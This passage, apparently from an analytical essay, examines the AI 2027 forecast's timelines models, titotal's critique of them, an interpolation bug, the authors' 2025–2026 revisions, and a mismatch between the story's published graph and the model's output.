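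The coded formula, by titotal's calculation, put the rate of progress in 2022 at about 0.6 times the rate at publication, which would make progress 66% faster at publication than in 2022. Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. Comparing the two figures assumes that AI gave researchers almost no help in early 2022, which is reasonable for a time before ChatGPT.

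The mismatch is larger than titotal's figures suggest. Jurkovic's estimate is for algorithmic progress alone, but the 0.6 is the overall rate of AI progress, which averages the multiplier on algorithmic progress with a constant rate of 1 for computing power. With Jurkovic's median inputs, the coded formula gives an overall rate of 0.6 to 0.7 for the start of 2022, depending on how the time horizon grows. For the average to be that low, the multiplier on algorithmic progress must be about 0.2 to 0.4. Algorithmic progress would then have been three to five times as fast in April 2025 as in early 2022.

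A multiplier below 1 also makes no sense here, because it would mean that researchers in 2022 worked at less than half the speed they would have reached without AI. For earlier dates, the coded formula takes the overall rate towards one half and the multiplier towards zero, which would mean that algorithmic progress had once almost stopped.

titotal suggested that the authors had expected their model to match Jurkovic's estimate automatically because they had set today's multiplier to 1.1. But the coded formula has no fixed level for research without AI, so 1.1 can be a large or a small increase depending on what came before. titotal calculated that for the multiplier to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, its value at the superhuman coder milestone would have to be only 1.17. This would leave almost no speedup.

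The intended formula passes the test. For earlier dates, its multiplier gets closer to 1 but never falls below it. With Jurkovic's median inputs, the multiplier is within 1% of 1 at the start of 2022. Algorithmic progress is then about 10% faster in April 2025 than at the start of 2022, which is well within his range.

Passing this test shows that the intended formula is consistent with Jurkovic's guess about the present. It provides no evidence for the guess, or for the assumption that the speedup grows exponentially until the milestone. Another curve could start at 1.1 and end at 8.5 but stay low for much longer, such as if AI agents become useful only once they can work without supervision. titotal complained that the write-up gave little justification for the shape of the curve, and that complaint still applies after the correction.

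### The authors' replies

Lifland replied under titotal's post the day it appeared, speaking for himself and Kokotajlo. He said they hadn't had time to look closely at the part about intermediate speedups and probably wouldn't, because it mostly concerned the original model, which they had since updated. The effect of the speedups seemed intuitively reasonable to them. But titotal had already noted that the updated code still contained the original speedup equation, so the update was no reason to set the objection aside. Intuition about the overall effect was also a poor check, because a forecast of 31 months instead of 39 doesn't look obviously wrong.

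The authors took a different view in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025. They blamed the poor backcast largely on the bug, which they credited titotal with finding. They had paid titotal $500 through a bounty for finding mistakes in their work. They maintained that the problems titotal had found did not make the model bad, and that forecasters do better with an imperfect model than with intuition alone.

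By then titotal had also run the original benchmarks-and-gaps model without the speedups, using Lifland's inputs. The median date for a superhuman coder moved about four years later, but the most likely date barely changed. titotal suspected that the gap estimates, which don't depend on the speedups, kept that date from moving.

### The "exponential" case

titotal also pointed out that the model's "exponential" case is not exponential in calendar time. Its time horizon doubles at regular intervals of 2024-months, but 2024-months pass more and more quickly as AI speeds up research. The authors agreed that they should have made this clear.

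Leaving aside the allowance for speed and cost, Jurkovic's median inputs give a total of 45 months for the ten doublings without help from AI. With the intended formula and his multiplier of 5.5 at the milestone, the doublings take about 32 months. The first takes 4.2 months and the tenth takes 1.6. With the formula as coded, all ten take about 27 months, slightly less than the 29 months they take with superexponential growth and no help from AI. The model's superexponential case combines that growth with help from AI, and the ten doublings then take 17 months as coded or 21 as intended.

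This affects comparisons with past data. titotal also ran the time-horizon curves backwards and found that the superexponential one, with the speedups included, did not fit METR's measurements at all. The exponential curve fit better, but still not strongly. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the bug makes the superexponential curve fit much better and the exponential curve fit worse. The authors called the improvement lucky, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. They also warned against relying too heavily on this test, because METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

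The bug probably explains both changes. In the exponential case, the coded formula sets AI progress in early 2022 at about 0.7 times its 2024 rate. This stretches a doubling time of four and a half months to about six and a half, close to the seven months that METR measured over 2019 to 2025. Without the bug, the horizon doubles every four and a half months in the past as well, which is too fast. In the superexponential case, earlier doublings take longer even without the bug. Going back in time, they take 5 months, then 5.6, 6.2 and 6.9. The bug stretched them further and made past growth too slow.

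## How the authors revised the model

The April 2025 model started from two guesses, the progress multiplier today and the multiplier at the superhuman coder milestone, and used a formula to fill in the values between them. The AI Futures Model, which replaced it in December 2025, calculates the multiplier at every point from how much coding the AI can do, how good the company's research taste is and how much experiment compute the company has. Its speedups before full automation are much smaller than the earlier model's.

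### How the new model produces speedups

As in Davidson's model, the central quantity is effective compute. The model runs in a loop:

1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do and how good AI's research taste is.
2. Human and AI coders together supply coding labour, which combines with experiment compute to give the company's output of experiments.
3. That output, multiplied by the average research taste at the company, gives research effort.
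4. Research effort raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns, and this raises effective compute.

Higher effective compute also lengthens the time horizon, but the horizon doesn't affect research inside the loop. One of the authors explained in a reply under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that the model uses it only to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The model converts METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute, then extends it until the horizon reaches the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder requires. It then fits an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do, which must match the forecaster's estimate of today's coding uplift and reach 100% at the Automated Coder's level. A longer required horizon therefore makes the curve rise more slowly, so AI helps less before it reaches that level.

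In a comment under the same post, Kwa summarised the equations. The one for coding labour is:

coding labour = (average of G^(−2) over all coding tasks)^(−1/2)

G is the total work, human and AI, that goes into a task. Because the power is negative, the tasks with the least work affect the result most, so plentiful AI work on some tasks makes up only slightly for scarce human work on others. If AI supplies unlimited work on a share f of the tasks and people spread their work over the rest, coding labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f)^1.5. This factor lies between Davidson's minimum and maximum.

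Two further steps reduce the gain. The model takes roughly the square root of coding labour, because many coders working in parallel achieve less than a few working faster. It then combines the result with experiment compute, using the same kind of formula as Whitfill and Wu and an elasticity of about 0.87. At that value, even infinite coding labour speeds up research by only a finite amount. The 90% interval for this ceiling is 2 to 201.

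The table shows the calculation for ceilings of 10 and 100, assuming unlimited AI work on the automated tasks and no change in chips or research taste.

| Share of coding tasks automated | Coding labour | After the square root | Research speed, ceiling of 10 | Research speed, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 32 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

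Even with the ceiling at 201, automating 90% of coding tasks makes research only 2.5 times as fast.

Research taste adds little at first. In Kwa's summary, a median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand has 3.7. AI replaces any researcher with worse taste, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. On these numbers, an AI with median taste raises the average by about 12%, and one as good as the best in a thousand raises it 3.4-fold. Kokotajlo's settings had AI matching the median researcher in about May 2030, some months after his median date for the Automated Coder, so most of the gain from taste comes after the period in dispute.

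### Data and judgement

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's measurements supply the recent time-horizon trend. The authors estimated how fast AI's research taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. A twelve-person survey gives some support to the assumed spread of taste among human researchers, though one author warned against relying on it heavily.

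The model's date for the Automated Coder depends heavily on two inputs that come mainly from judgement. One is the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median was three years of work and Lifland's was about 125 years. Kwa thought both were far longer than necessary for coding to stop being the main constraint on research. He also pointed out that nobody knows exactly what a three-year horizon means. An AI with one might need as much feedback from a manager as a human employee would over three years, or much less.

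The other input is how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa notes that this input alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that switching to exponential growth delayed his own date by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought it forward to 2030.

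The recent data don't settle which kind of growth to expect. The horizon has grown faster since 2024, as it would if growth were superexponential. In December, Kokotajlo leaned against that explanation because scores on other benchmarks had also begun rising faster, and there is no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth in those. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They can't keep expanding it at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute.

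Kwa built a simpler model that does without the time horizon and has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its equation for software efficiency S is:

growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. This share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and Kwa puts it between 25% and 50% in January 2026. His ranges for the exponents imply that α is at most 0.35, so extra labour has a fairly weak effect. Research runs about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI when half of the tasks are automated, and 1.6 to 5 times as fast when 99% are.

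Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, close to the date the more complex model gave in December. The agreement suggests that a date near 2032 doesn't depend on the time horizon or on large early speedups, since computing power grows quickly in both models. But it isn't independent confirmation, because Kwa took his inputs partly from other forecasting models and partly from asking around. He calls them educated guesses.

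### The five-year difference

The April and December 2025 forecasts are hard to compare because the new headline milestone, the Automated Coder, is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, and because the forecasters adjust the model's output before stating their own views. The AI Futures Project published a comparison that avoids both problems by using the superhuman coder milestone for both models and setting every input to Lifland's median. It uses the time-horizon method for the old model.

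On this basis, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 with superexponential growth in the time horizon and in September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model puts it in December 2031. The difference is about five years in the superexponential case and three and a quarter in the exponential case. The authors concentrate on the five years because Lifland's median input in the new model also implies superexponential growth. They break the difference down as follows:

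| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Weaker speedups before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to software progress | about 1 year |

The speedups are weaker for two reasons. The new model includes diminishing returns, which the authors say they had left out of the old one without realising it. It also gives lower multipliers to AI that falls short of a superhuman coder.

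The bug in the old code accounts for only half of the drop in these intermediate multipliers. The other half occurs because even the formula the authors had meant to use was more optimistic than the new model. The bug therefore explains at most one year of the five-year difference.

New evidence played a small part in the revision, and the authors say that improvements to the model changed their views more. They attribute 0.6 years of the delay to 80% time horizons that grew more slowly than Lifland's earlier median had predicted. This figure leaves out the strong 50% horizon result of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025.

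The new model still gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date. It has also had errors, including one the authors fixed in January 2026 that slightly changed its dates for the superhuman coder.

The forecasters' own estimates changed less than their models' did. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was already 2030, over a year later than the model's, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. Kokotajlo's was 2028. Lifland again added more than a year to the new model's estimate, to account for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data.

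### The 2026 updates

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he shortened his horizon requirement, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each man's new median falls in the year he had given a year earlier for the superhuman coder, a harder milestone.

In August the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, one that extrapolates coding uplift and one that extrapolates revenue. Kokotajlo had written in December that coding uplift would be a much better trend to follow than the time horizon if someone had measured it every six months. Forecasters' estimates of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs range from a year to more than a century, but they disagree less about how much an Automated Coder would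 multiply coders' output.

The simple version of the uplift method has three inputs: today's coding uplift, the uplift at the Automated Coder, and how quickly the gain grows. The gain is uplift minus 1. If u is today's uplift and the gain doubles every d months, then after t months:

uplift = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median for d is five months. If uplift rises from 1.5 to 10, the gain (uplift minus 1) grows 18-fold, from 0.5 to 9. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Kokotajlo puts today's uplift at 2 and the Automated Coder's at 20. That increase would also take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

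The next table keeps the target at 20 and varies the other two inputs.

| Coding uplift today | Doubling time of the gain | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 |

The first two values for today's uplift are the ends of the range from a METR study. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because METR thinks people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The value of 4 is the average from an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo chose 2 as a judgement between these values, also drawing on a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI makes AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive.

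The evidence for the doubling time is weaker and comes from surveys of Anthropic employees about two models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the median answer was 1.25 among staff chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the geometric mean was 4. The gain (the answer minus 1) thus rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was more capable than expected from Anthropic's long-term trend, and adjusting for that lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

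The two figures are different kinds of average, and the first comes from a selected group of heavy users. The authors accept that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this matters only if the bias has grown. They are right if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor. If people instead overstate the whole uplift by 20%, the true values are 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain doubled about every five weeks. The early gain was so small that a modest error in it greatly changes the doubling time.

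A commenter on the August announcement raised a more basic objection. Coding uplift measures how much people achieve with AI, while an Automated Coder has to work without human coders. If AI contributes nothing on its own, no measured speedup would justify dismissing the programmers. The full model handles this by assuming an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, so AI eventually becomes able to do every coding task. The authors argue that it would be unrealistic for people to stay better at some important coding tasks forever.

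The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point increase in the score. The authors also guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder, and extend the relationship to that amount.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs. The methods also share the rest of the model, including how it treats experiment compute and diminishing returns.

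In the August version, the authors also corrected for double counting. They had assumed that today's pace of progress is what human researchers would achieve alone, then added AI's help. But if AI already speeds up research, the observed trend includes some of that help, and counting it again makes the forecast too early. They made the correction because they now think the present speedup is too large to ignore.

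Overall, the August forecasts were slightly earlier than April's. They apply only if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. The project had previously left this unclear, so the two sets of dates may not be strictly comparable. Brendan Halstead joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster for this update. He got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

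The August update appears to be the project's latest as of early October 2026. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had affected the forecast. One of the authors thought it had not, because the forecast already assumes a more powerful model will appear every few months.

The two main forecasters still disagree, despite more evidence. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task were no closer than before, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Lifland told readers of the AI Futures Project that, apart from the model's inputs, the biggest reason they disagree about when the Automated Coder will arrive is probably intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents is on track to produce one in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland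 feels that it will take longer.

### Testing the revised model

Most of the delay the authors added to their forecast in December came from fixing faults in the old model. titotal's criticism had exposed the bug. Davidson's model had already included diminishing returns in 2023, so adding them brought the forecast into line with existing theory and required no new data. When the authors moved the forecast back towards earlier dates in 2026, they relied more on observation, chiefly of how new models performed, but they still had to judge what that performance implied about full automation.

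When a reader asked titotal to review the new model, titotal first wanted to see some attempt to validate it against real data. Titotal thought METR's simple exponential trend had held up for nearly a year after publication, while the superexponential growth in the *AI 2027* model had not appeared, so the authors needed a strong case for trusting their next model. Another commenter in the same discussion thought it was more important to know what a one-year time horizon would mean in practice than whether AI would reach it in three years or seven.

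Past data can partly validate the model by showing whether it reproduces the growth of the time horizon, but they contain little information about speedups from AI. Kwa wanted to test his own model on the years before 2026 but concluded that this probably wasn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The AI Futures Model has the same problem, since any speedup curve that stays near 1 until 2025 fits the past equally well, whether it then rises steeply or hardly at all.

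The uplift method can at least be tested soon. With Kokotajlo's inputs, it predicts that coding uplift will reach 3 by about January 2027 and 5 by about June 2027. Testing this prediction requires better measurements than the staff surveys that produced the doubling time.

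## Whether the published graphs matched the models

The curve that many readers associate with *AI 2027* appeared in a side note to the story, under the heading "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". It ran through the 80% time horizons of past AI models and then rose steeply towards a superhuman coder. titotal did not find the curve anywhere in the timelines model's code, although it looked like that model's output.

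After publication, Scott Alexander shared an updated version of the graph on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, as AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo posted one on Twitter with a new model's result added. He called the result consistent with the forecast's controversial superexponential growth, but thought it was much too early to be sure. Both called such results weak evidence. But new results that fit the curve can support the forecast only if the curve came from the forecast.

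### The differences titotal found

Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model had not produced the curve. The curve was meant only to give a rough sense of the model. The table compares the curve with the model.

| | Graph | Timelines model |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on each successive doubling | 15% | 10% |
| 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 minutes, later corrected to 15 | 15 minutes |
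| Success rate | 80% at first, 50% in a later version | 80% only |
| AI's help with research | no separate calculation | recalculated for every simulated day |
| Inputs | no forecaster or method named | a separate set for each forecaster |
| Effect of adding new data | the authors adjusted the curve | none |

The wrong value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the last data point one doubling too high, and a doubling takes four and a half months at the model's initial pace. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post explaining how the forecast uses time horizons, and the timelines write-up both give the correct value of 15 minutes.

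The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two oldest models in METR's data. The authors told titotal that these models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal doubted this because the graph included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds, compared with two seconds for GPT-3. Adding the two models back made the curve fit the data less well.

Some of these faults were slips that the authors fixed quickly. For example, Alexander posted a graph of 50% horizons labeled as 80%, and corrected it when titotal told him. The 15% figure was a deliberate choice, and it has a much larger effect on the forecast.

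### Why the percentage matters

Suppose that the first doubling of the time horizon takes T months, and each later doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before. The doublings then take T, T(1 − a), T(1 − a)² and so on. Together, the first n of them take:

T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)^n approaches zero, so the total never exceeds T/a, and the horizon doubles infinitely many times within that period. With a first doubling of 4.5 months starting in April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months (January 2029) if a is 10%, and after 30 months (October 2027) if a is 15%. AI's help with research would make both dates earlier.

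The timelines write-up described this rule in words. titotal turned it into an equation for the horizon after t months, starting from H0:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − at/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The equation stops making sense after the date T/a. When titotal used it with the model's 10% to calculate the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

The next table applies the equation to a starting horizon of 15 minutes, without any help from AI.

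| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours | 239 hours |
| 29 | 22 hours | 225 hours | about 250 work-years |

The three curves meet after 4.5 months because they share the same first doubling. After a year they are still less than half a doubling apart. The models released in the months after *AI 2027* could therefore help show whether horizons were doubling faster than METR's long-run average of seven months, but not whether each doubling was getting 15% easier, 10% easier or no easier at all.

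In the later rows, the percentage matters more than almost anything else. At 15%, the curve reaches Jurkovic's requirement, a month and a half, after 24 months, and Lifland's, ten years, less than four months later. Yet the April 2025 model fixed the percentage at 10% in every superexponential run, with no allowance for uncertainty, which titotal called crazy. Lifland later changed this.

A Reddit user showed that the starting time horizon has little effect on the simulation by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. Starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter adds about 36 doublings. These would take more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant, but they delay Jurkovic's milestone by only about 15 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

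In a long reply to titotal, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that this exposed a flaw but thought it mattered little in practice. He argued that the reasons for expecting doublings to get easier apply only once AI can handle tasks that last minutes, so nobody should start the curve at nanoseconds. He also didn't mind that the formula gives nonsense once progress becomes infinitely fast. Both points are reasonable, but they don't justify choosing 10% over 5% or 15%.

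Past data can't settle the choice either. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. One followed the forecast's superexponential rule, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the last, and the other used a formula of titotal's own. The two fitted about equally well, and better than the curves the forecast used. But by 2030 the first reaches an infinite horizon, while the second reaches only a few months. Lifland conceded that his choice of function was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible.

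### Where the 15% came from

Lifland explained the figure after the critique appeared. He had extended a simplified superexponential curve and set the percentage so that the curve reached a superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the story. He set the horizon required for a superhuman coder at a value similar to his own median. The simplified curve left out AI's help with research, and he suggested that raising the percentage from 10% to 15% could be seen as a crude allowance for it.

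With Jurkovic's median inputs, the graph's 15% rule understated how fast the model's superexponential runs climb. Ten doublings take 24 months under the rule, but 17 months in the model's superexponential case as coded, or 21 without the interpolation bug. Both model figures include AI's help. The larger problem is that Lifland chose the percentage to match the story's date, so the curve can't be evidence for that date.

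Lifland also ran the simulation many times and plotted only the runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, against the published curve. The curve was barely within their range, and he told titotal that he now agreed it was not representative.

In a public reply for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland apologised for the graph and promised to fix the problem in future communications. The graph was one of three points for which they awarded titotal the $500 bounty. Another was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to, which the forecast had counted in favour of superexponential growth. titotal pointed out that these shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

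### The charge of deception

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, called including the graph deceptive and thought it should never have existed. He asked why the authors had invented a curve when they could have plotted a model run that matched the story. He worried that the mathematics gave the forecast credibility but had little to do with the authors' real decisions.

Lifland recalled that he had planned to use a typical run from the model but ran out of time before the deadline. He hadn't checked the graph against the model before publication, and he accepted that he should have given this higher priority or labelled the graph more clearly. He left readers to judge how deceptive the graph was. Kokotajlo agreed that they should have used a real run, but said it would have been annoying and taken more time, and that the 15% curve had seemed a good enough approximation given the "massive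 error bars".

Lifland's account fits haste better than an attempt to mislead, and his public comparison made his own graph look worse. But Kokotajlo's defence undermines the way he and Alexander used the graph. If the uncertainty is so wide that a curve the model didn't produce is acceptable, a new result that falls on that curve is little evidence for the model.

According to Lifland, the new models would have been slightly above a correct curve instead of right on it, which would have been very slight evidence for even faster progress than in the story. That doesn't excuse the mistake, since readers couldn't have known in which direction the graph was wrong.

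Mowshowitz conceded that the 15% figure and the description of the curve as the authors' projection weren't great, but thought the graph still gave a rough idea of the forecast. He also argued that titotal was holding *AI 2027* to the standards of a physics model. In his view, people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and a rough estimate with stated reasons helps them more than no estimate. This is a good argument for publishing an uncertain model, but it doesn't apply to a graph that readers took for the model's output, because an accurate label would have been easy to add.

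Another commenter was harsher, arguing that if small changes in the inputs greatly change the result, and forecasters pick the inputs that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland accepted that so many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust the forecast. But he said he had tried not to tune them to his existing beliefs, and that the modelling had changed his mind and Kokotajlo's.

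### The RE-Bench curve

The benchmarks-and-gaps method had a similar mismatch. It starts from the date when AI saturates METR's RE-Bench tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5. The top AI score at the time was about 0.6, close to what a median human expert achieved in eight hours. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past top scores and extended it to predict saturation in 2026.

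The simulation never used that prediction. It drew the saturation date from ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves:

| Source of the date | 80% interval for saturation |
|---|---|
| Curve fit | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

The rest of the method counts forward from the saturation date, so moving that date by six months moves the forecast by about six months. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed the forecasters' ranges, and he defended using judgement to adjust a calculation.

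titotal at first called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up, believing that the write-up never listed the saturation dates used in the simulation. A table in the RE-Bench section did list them. titotal added a correction and apologised for the word "falsehood", but still thought the write-up gave the impression that the dates came from the curve.

That remaining complaint is fair. The table came soon after the curve, but Lifland and Jurkovic did not explain why their ranges differed so much from it. They said only that the curve probably overestimated the rate of progress slightly, because METR had reported no new top scores in early 2025. That would justify expecting saturation later than the curve predicts, but Jurkovic's range is earlier than the curve's at both ends.

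The curve was also a weak guide to the date. An S-shaped curve levels off at a ceiling, and early data contain little information about where that ceiling is. When titotal used a computer to fit the ceiling to the scores, the result implied that AI had nearly reached its maximum already. Lifland reasonably dismissed that result, since METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. The forecast instead assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and reported that moving it by 0.25 shifted the date by around half a year.

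They had tested only ceilings well above their target. If the steepness of the curve stays the same, the rise from 0.6 to 1.5 takes about 25% longer with a ceiling of 1.75 than with one of 2.0. With a ceiling of 1.67 it takes about 40% longer, and with a ceiling of 1.5 or less the curve never reaches 1.5. The 1.67 figure is from Lifland and Jurkovic's own write-up, and is the average of the midpoints of the ceilings that RE-Bench's creators had estimated for its tasks.

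Lifland agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model at all. It was partly left over from a version he and Jurkovic had built before METR published its work on time horizons.

### Which came first, the story or the model

Kokotajlo had chosen 2027 before the timelines model existed in its final form, though someone reading the website could easily assume that the models came first and the story's dates were taken from them. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his past estimates of when AGI would arrive, meaning AI that matches top human experts at almost every cognitive task. His median was 2027 from December 2022, and still 2027 in January 2024, when work on the first draft began.

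Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and at the time gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as the main reason. The authors considered moving the story back a year but decided against it, partly because the change would not have affected the story's implications.

METR's time-horizon trend had even less influence. Kokotajlo said that he and his co-authors had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published it. AI Futures Project's blog post on time horizons gives a different impression. It describes simulations that peak around 2027 and says that other methods peaked in the same year, "so that was nice and convenient and we named the scenario 'AI 2027'". The team may have chosen the title late, but it had already set the dates.

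The other supplements shaped the story to different degrees. Kokotajlo said the authors imported the compute forecast directly into the story and used the takeoff forecast to help choose the milestones and their multipliers. He said they used the timelines model mostly to check whether 2027 was plausible, and would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the model that it wasn't.

Oliver Habryka, who had helped with *AI 2027*, went further and compared the timelines supplement to a quick estimate made in the middle of a blog post to confirm that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo thought this comparison undersold the supplements but was somewhat accurate. Another commenter replied that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models hadn't generated the story.

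Lifland estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the story. Everyone who reviewed the later drafts received the model, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it. The FutureSearch forecasters did review it, mainly to supply their own inputs. None of them raised the problems that titotal later found.

If the model was only a check, errors in it don't refute the story. But its thousands of simulated runs also add less support than they seem to, because the forecasters chose most of the inputs by judgement. The check was somewhat independent of Kokotajlo's view. Lifland's median for AGI was still 2035 in mid-2024. According to the AI Futures Project, he moved it to 2032 that December, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected.

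### The corrections

In June 2025, Lifland was undecided about adding a prominent warning that the timelines forecast depended on judgement. He feared that readers outside his community would dismiss the forecast as useless if he did, though he admitted that this might be a rationalisation. Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up still had no such warning in October.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain, and explained that there isn't enough evidence to do without such judgment. They also marked several smaller edits in response to titotal's criticisms. In these, they clarified that "exponential" describes growth before any help from AI, and limited their claim about the RE-Bench ceiling to the range they had tested. They disclosed the interpolation bug as well.

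The AI Futures Project replaced the story's original time-horizon graph that same month. By then the incorrect curve had been on the website for about eight months, including six after Lifland agreed that it misrepresented the model.

When the AI Futures Project released its new model, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others reported that the forecasters had delayed their prediction, but they mistakenly compared different kinds of dates. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the forecasters' mode, or most likely year. The median falls later than the mode when, as here, the forecast allows for very long delays.

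In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028. In January 2026, it was December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. The delay looks a year longer if the old mode is compared with the new median. Some reports also treated the new model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In early 2026 it added a paragraph to the story's foreword explaining that the authors had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. It also changed the new model's default inputs to Kokotajlo's. Its own blog had helped to cause the confusion, because a post on time horizons gave 2027 as the "best guess" for superhuman coders and put the medians, which ranged from October 2027 to January 2032, in a footnote.

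### How to check a forecast graph

Readers can test a graph like this one without understanding the whole model:

- **Measure the curve against its caption.** On the original *AI 2027* graph, titotal read off about a year and a half for the rise from 8 to 16 seconds and only a year for the next doubling. That is a drop of a third, which doesn't match the 15% in the caption.
- **Compare the plotted points with the original data.** Look for missing models and check the success rate. A 50% horizon is roughly four times as long as an 80% horizon for the same AI. Confusing them shifts a point by two doublings, or nine months of progress at the forecast's starting pace.
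- **Find out when the authors last changed the curve.** Only results that came out after that date can test it.
- **Work out when rival curves separate.** With a first doubling of four and a half months, the 15% curve takes about 15 months to get one full doubling ahead of steady exponential growth. The 10% curve takes about 19. Results from before then can hardly tell the curves apart.
- **Ask which runs the curve represents.** It could be a typical run, a run with every input at its median, or one that the authors picked because it matches a story. If they published the code, someone can run it and see whether any run looks like the graph.
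- **Put in an absurd starting value.** If the forecast date barely moves, the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on how capable AI is today.

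## Controlled experiments

A programmer who finishes a task early with AI's help may have picked an easy task. Randomized trials address this by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI. In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, METR found that AI made experienced programmers slower. The trial tested the tools in use when *AI 2027* came out, and METR got a different result when it repeated the experiment with newer tools.

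### METR's first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

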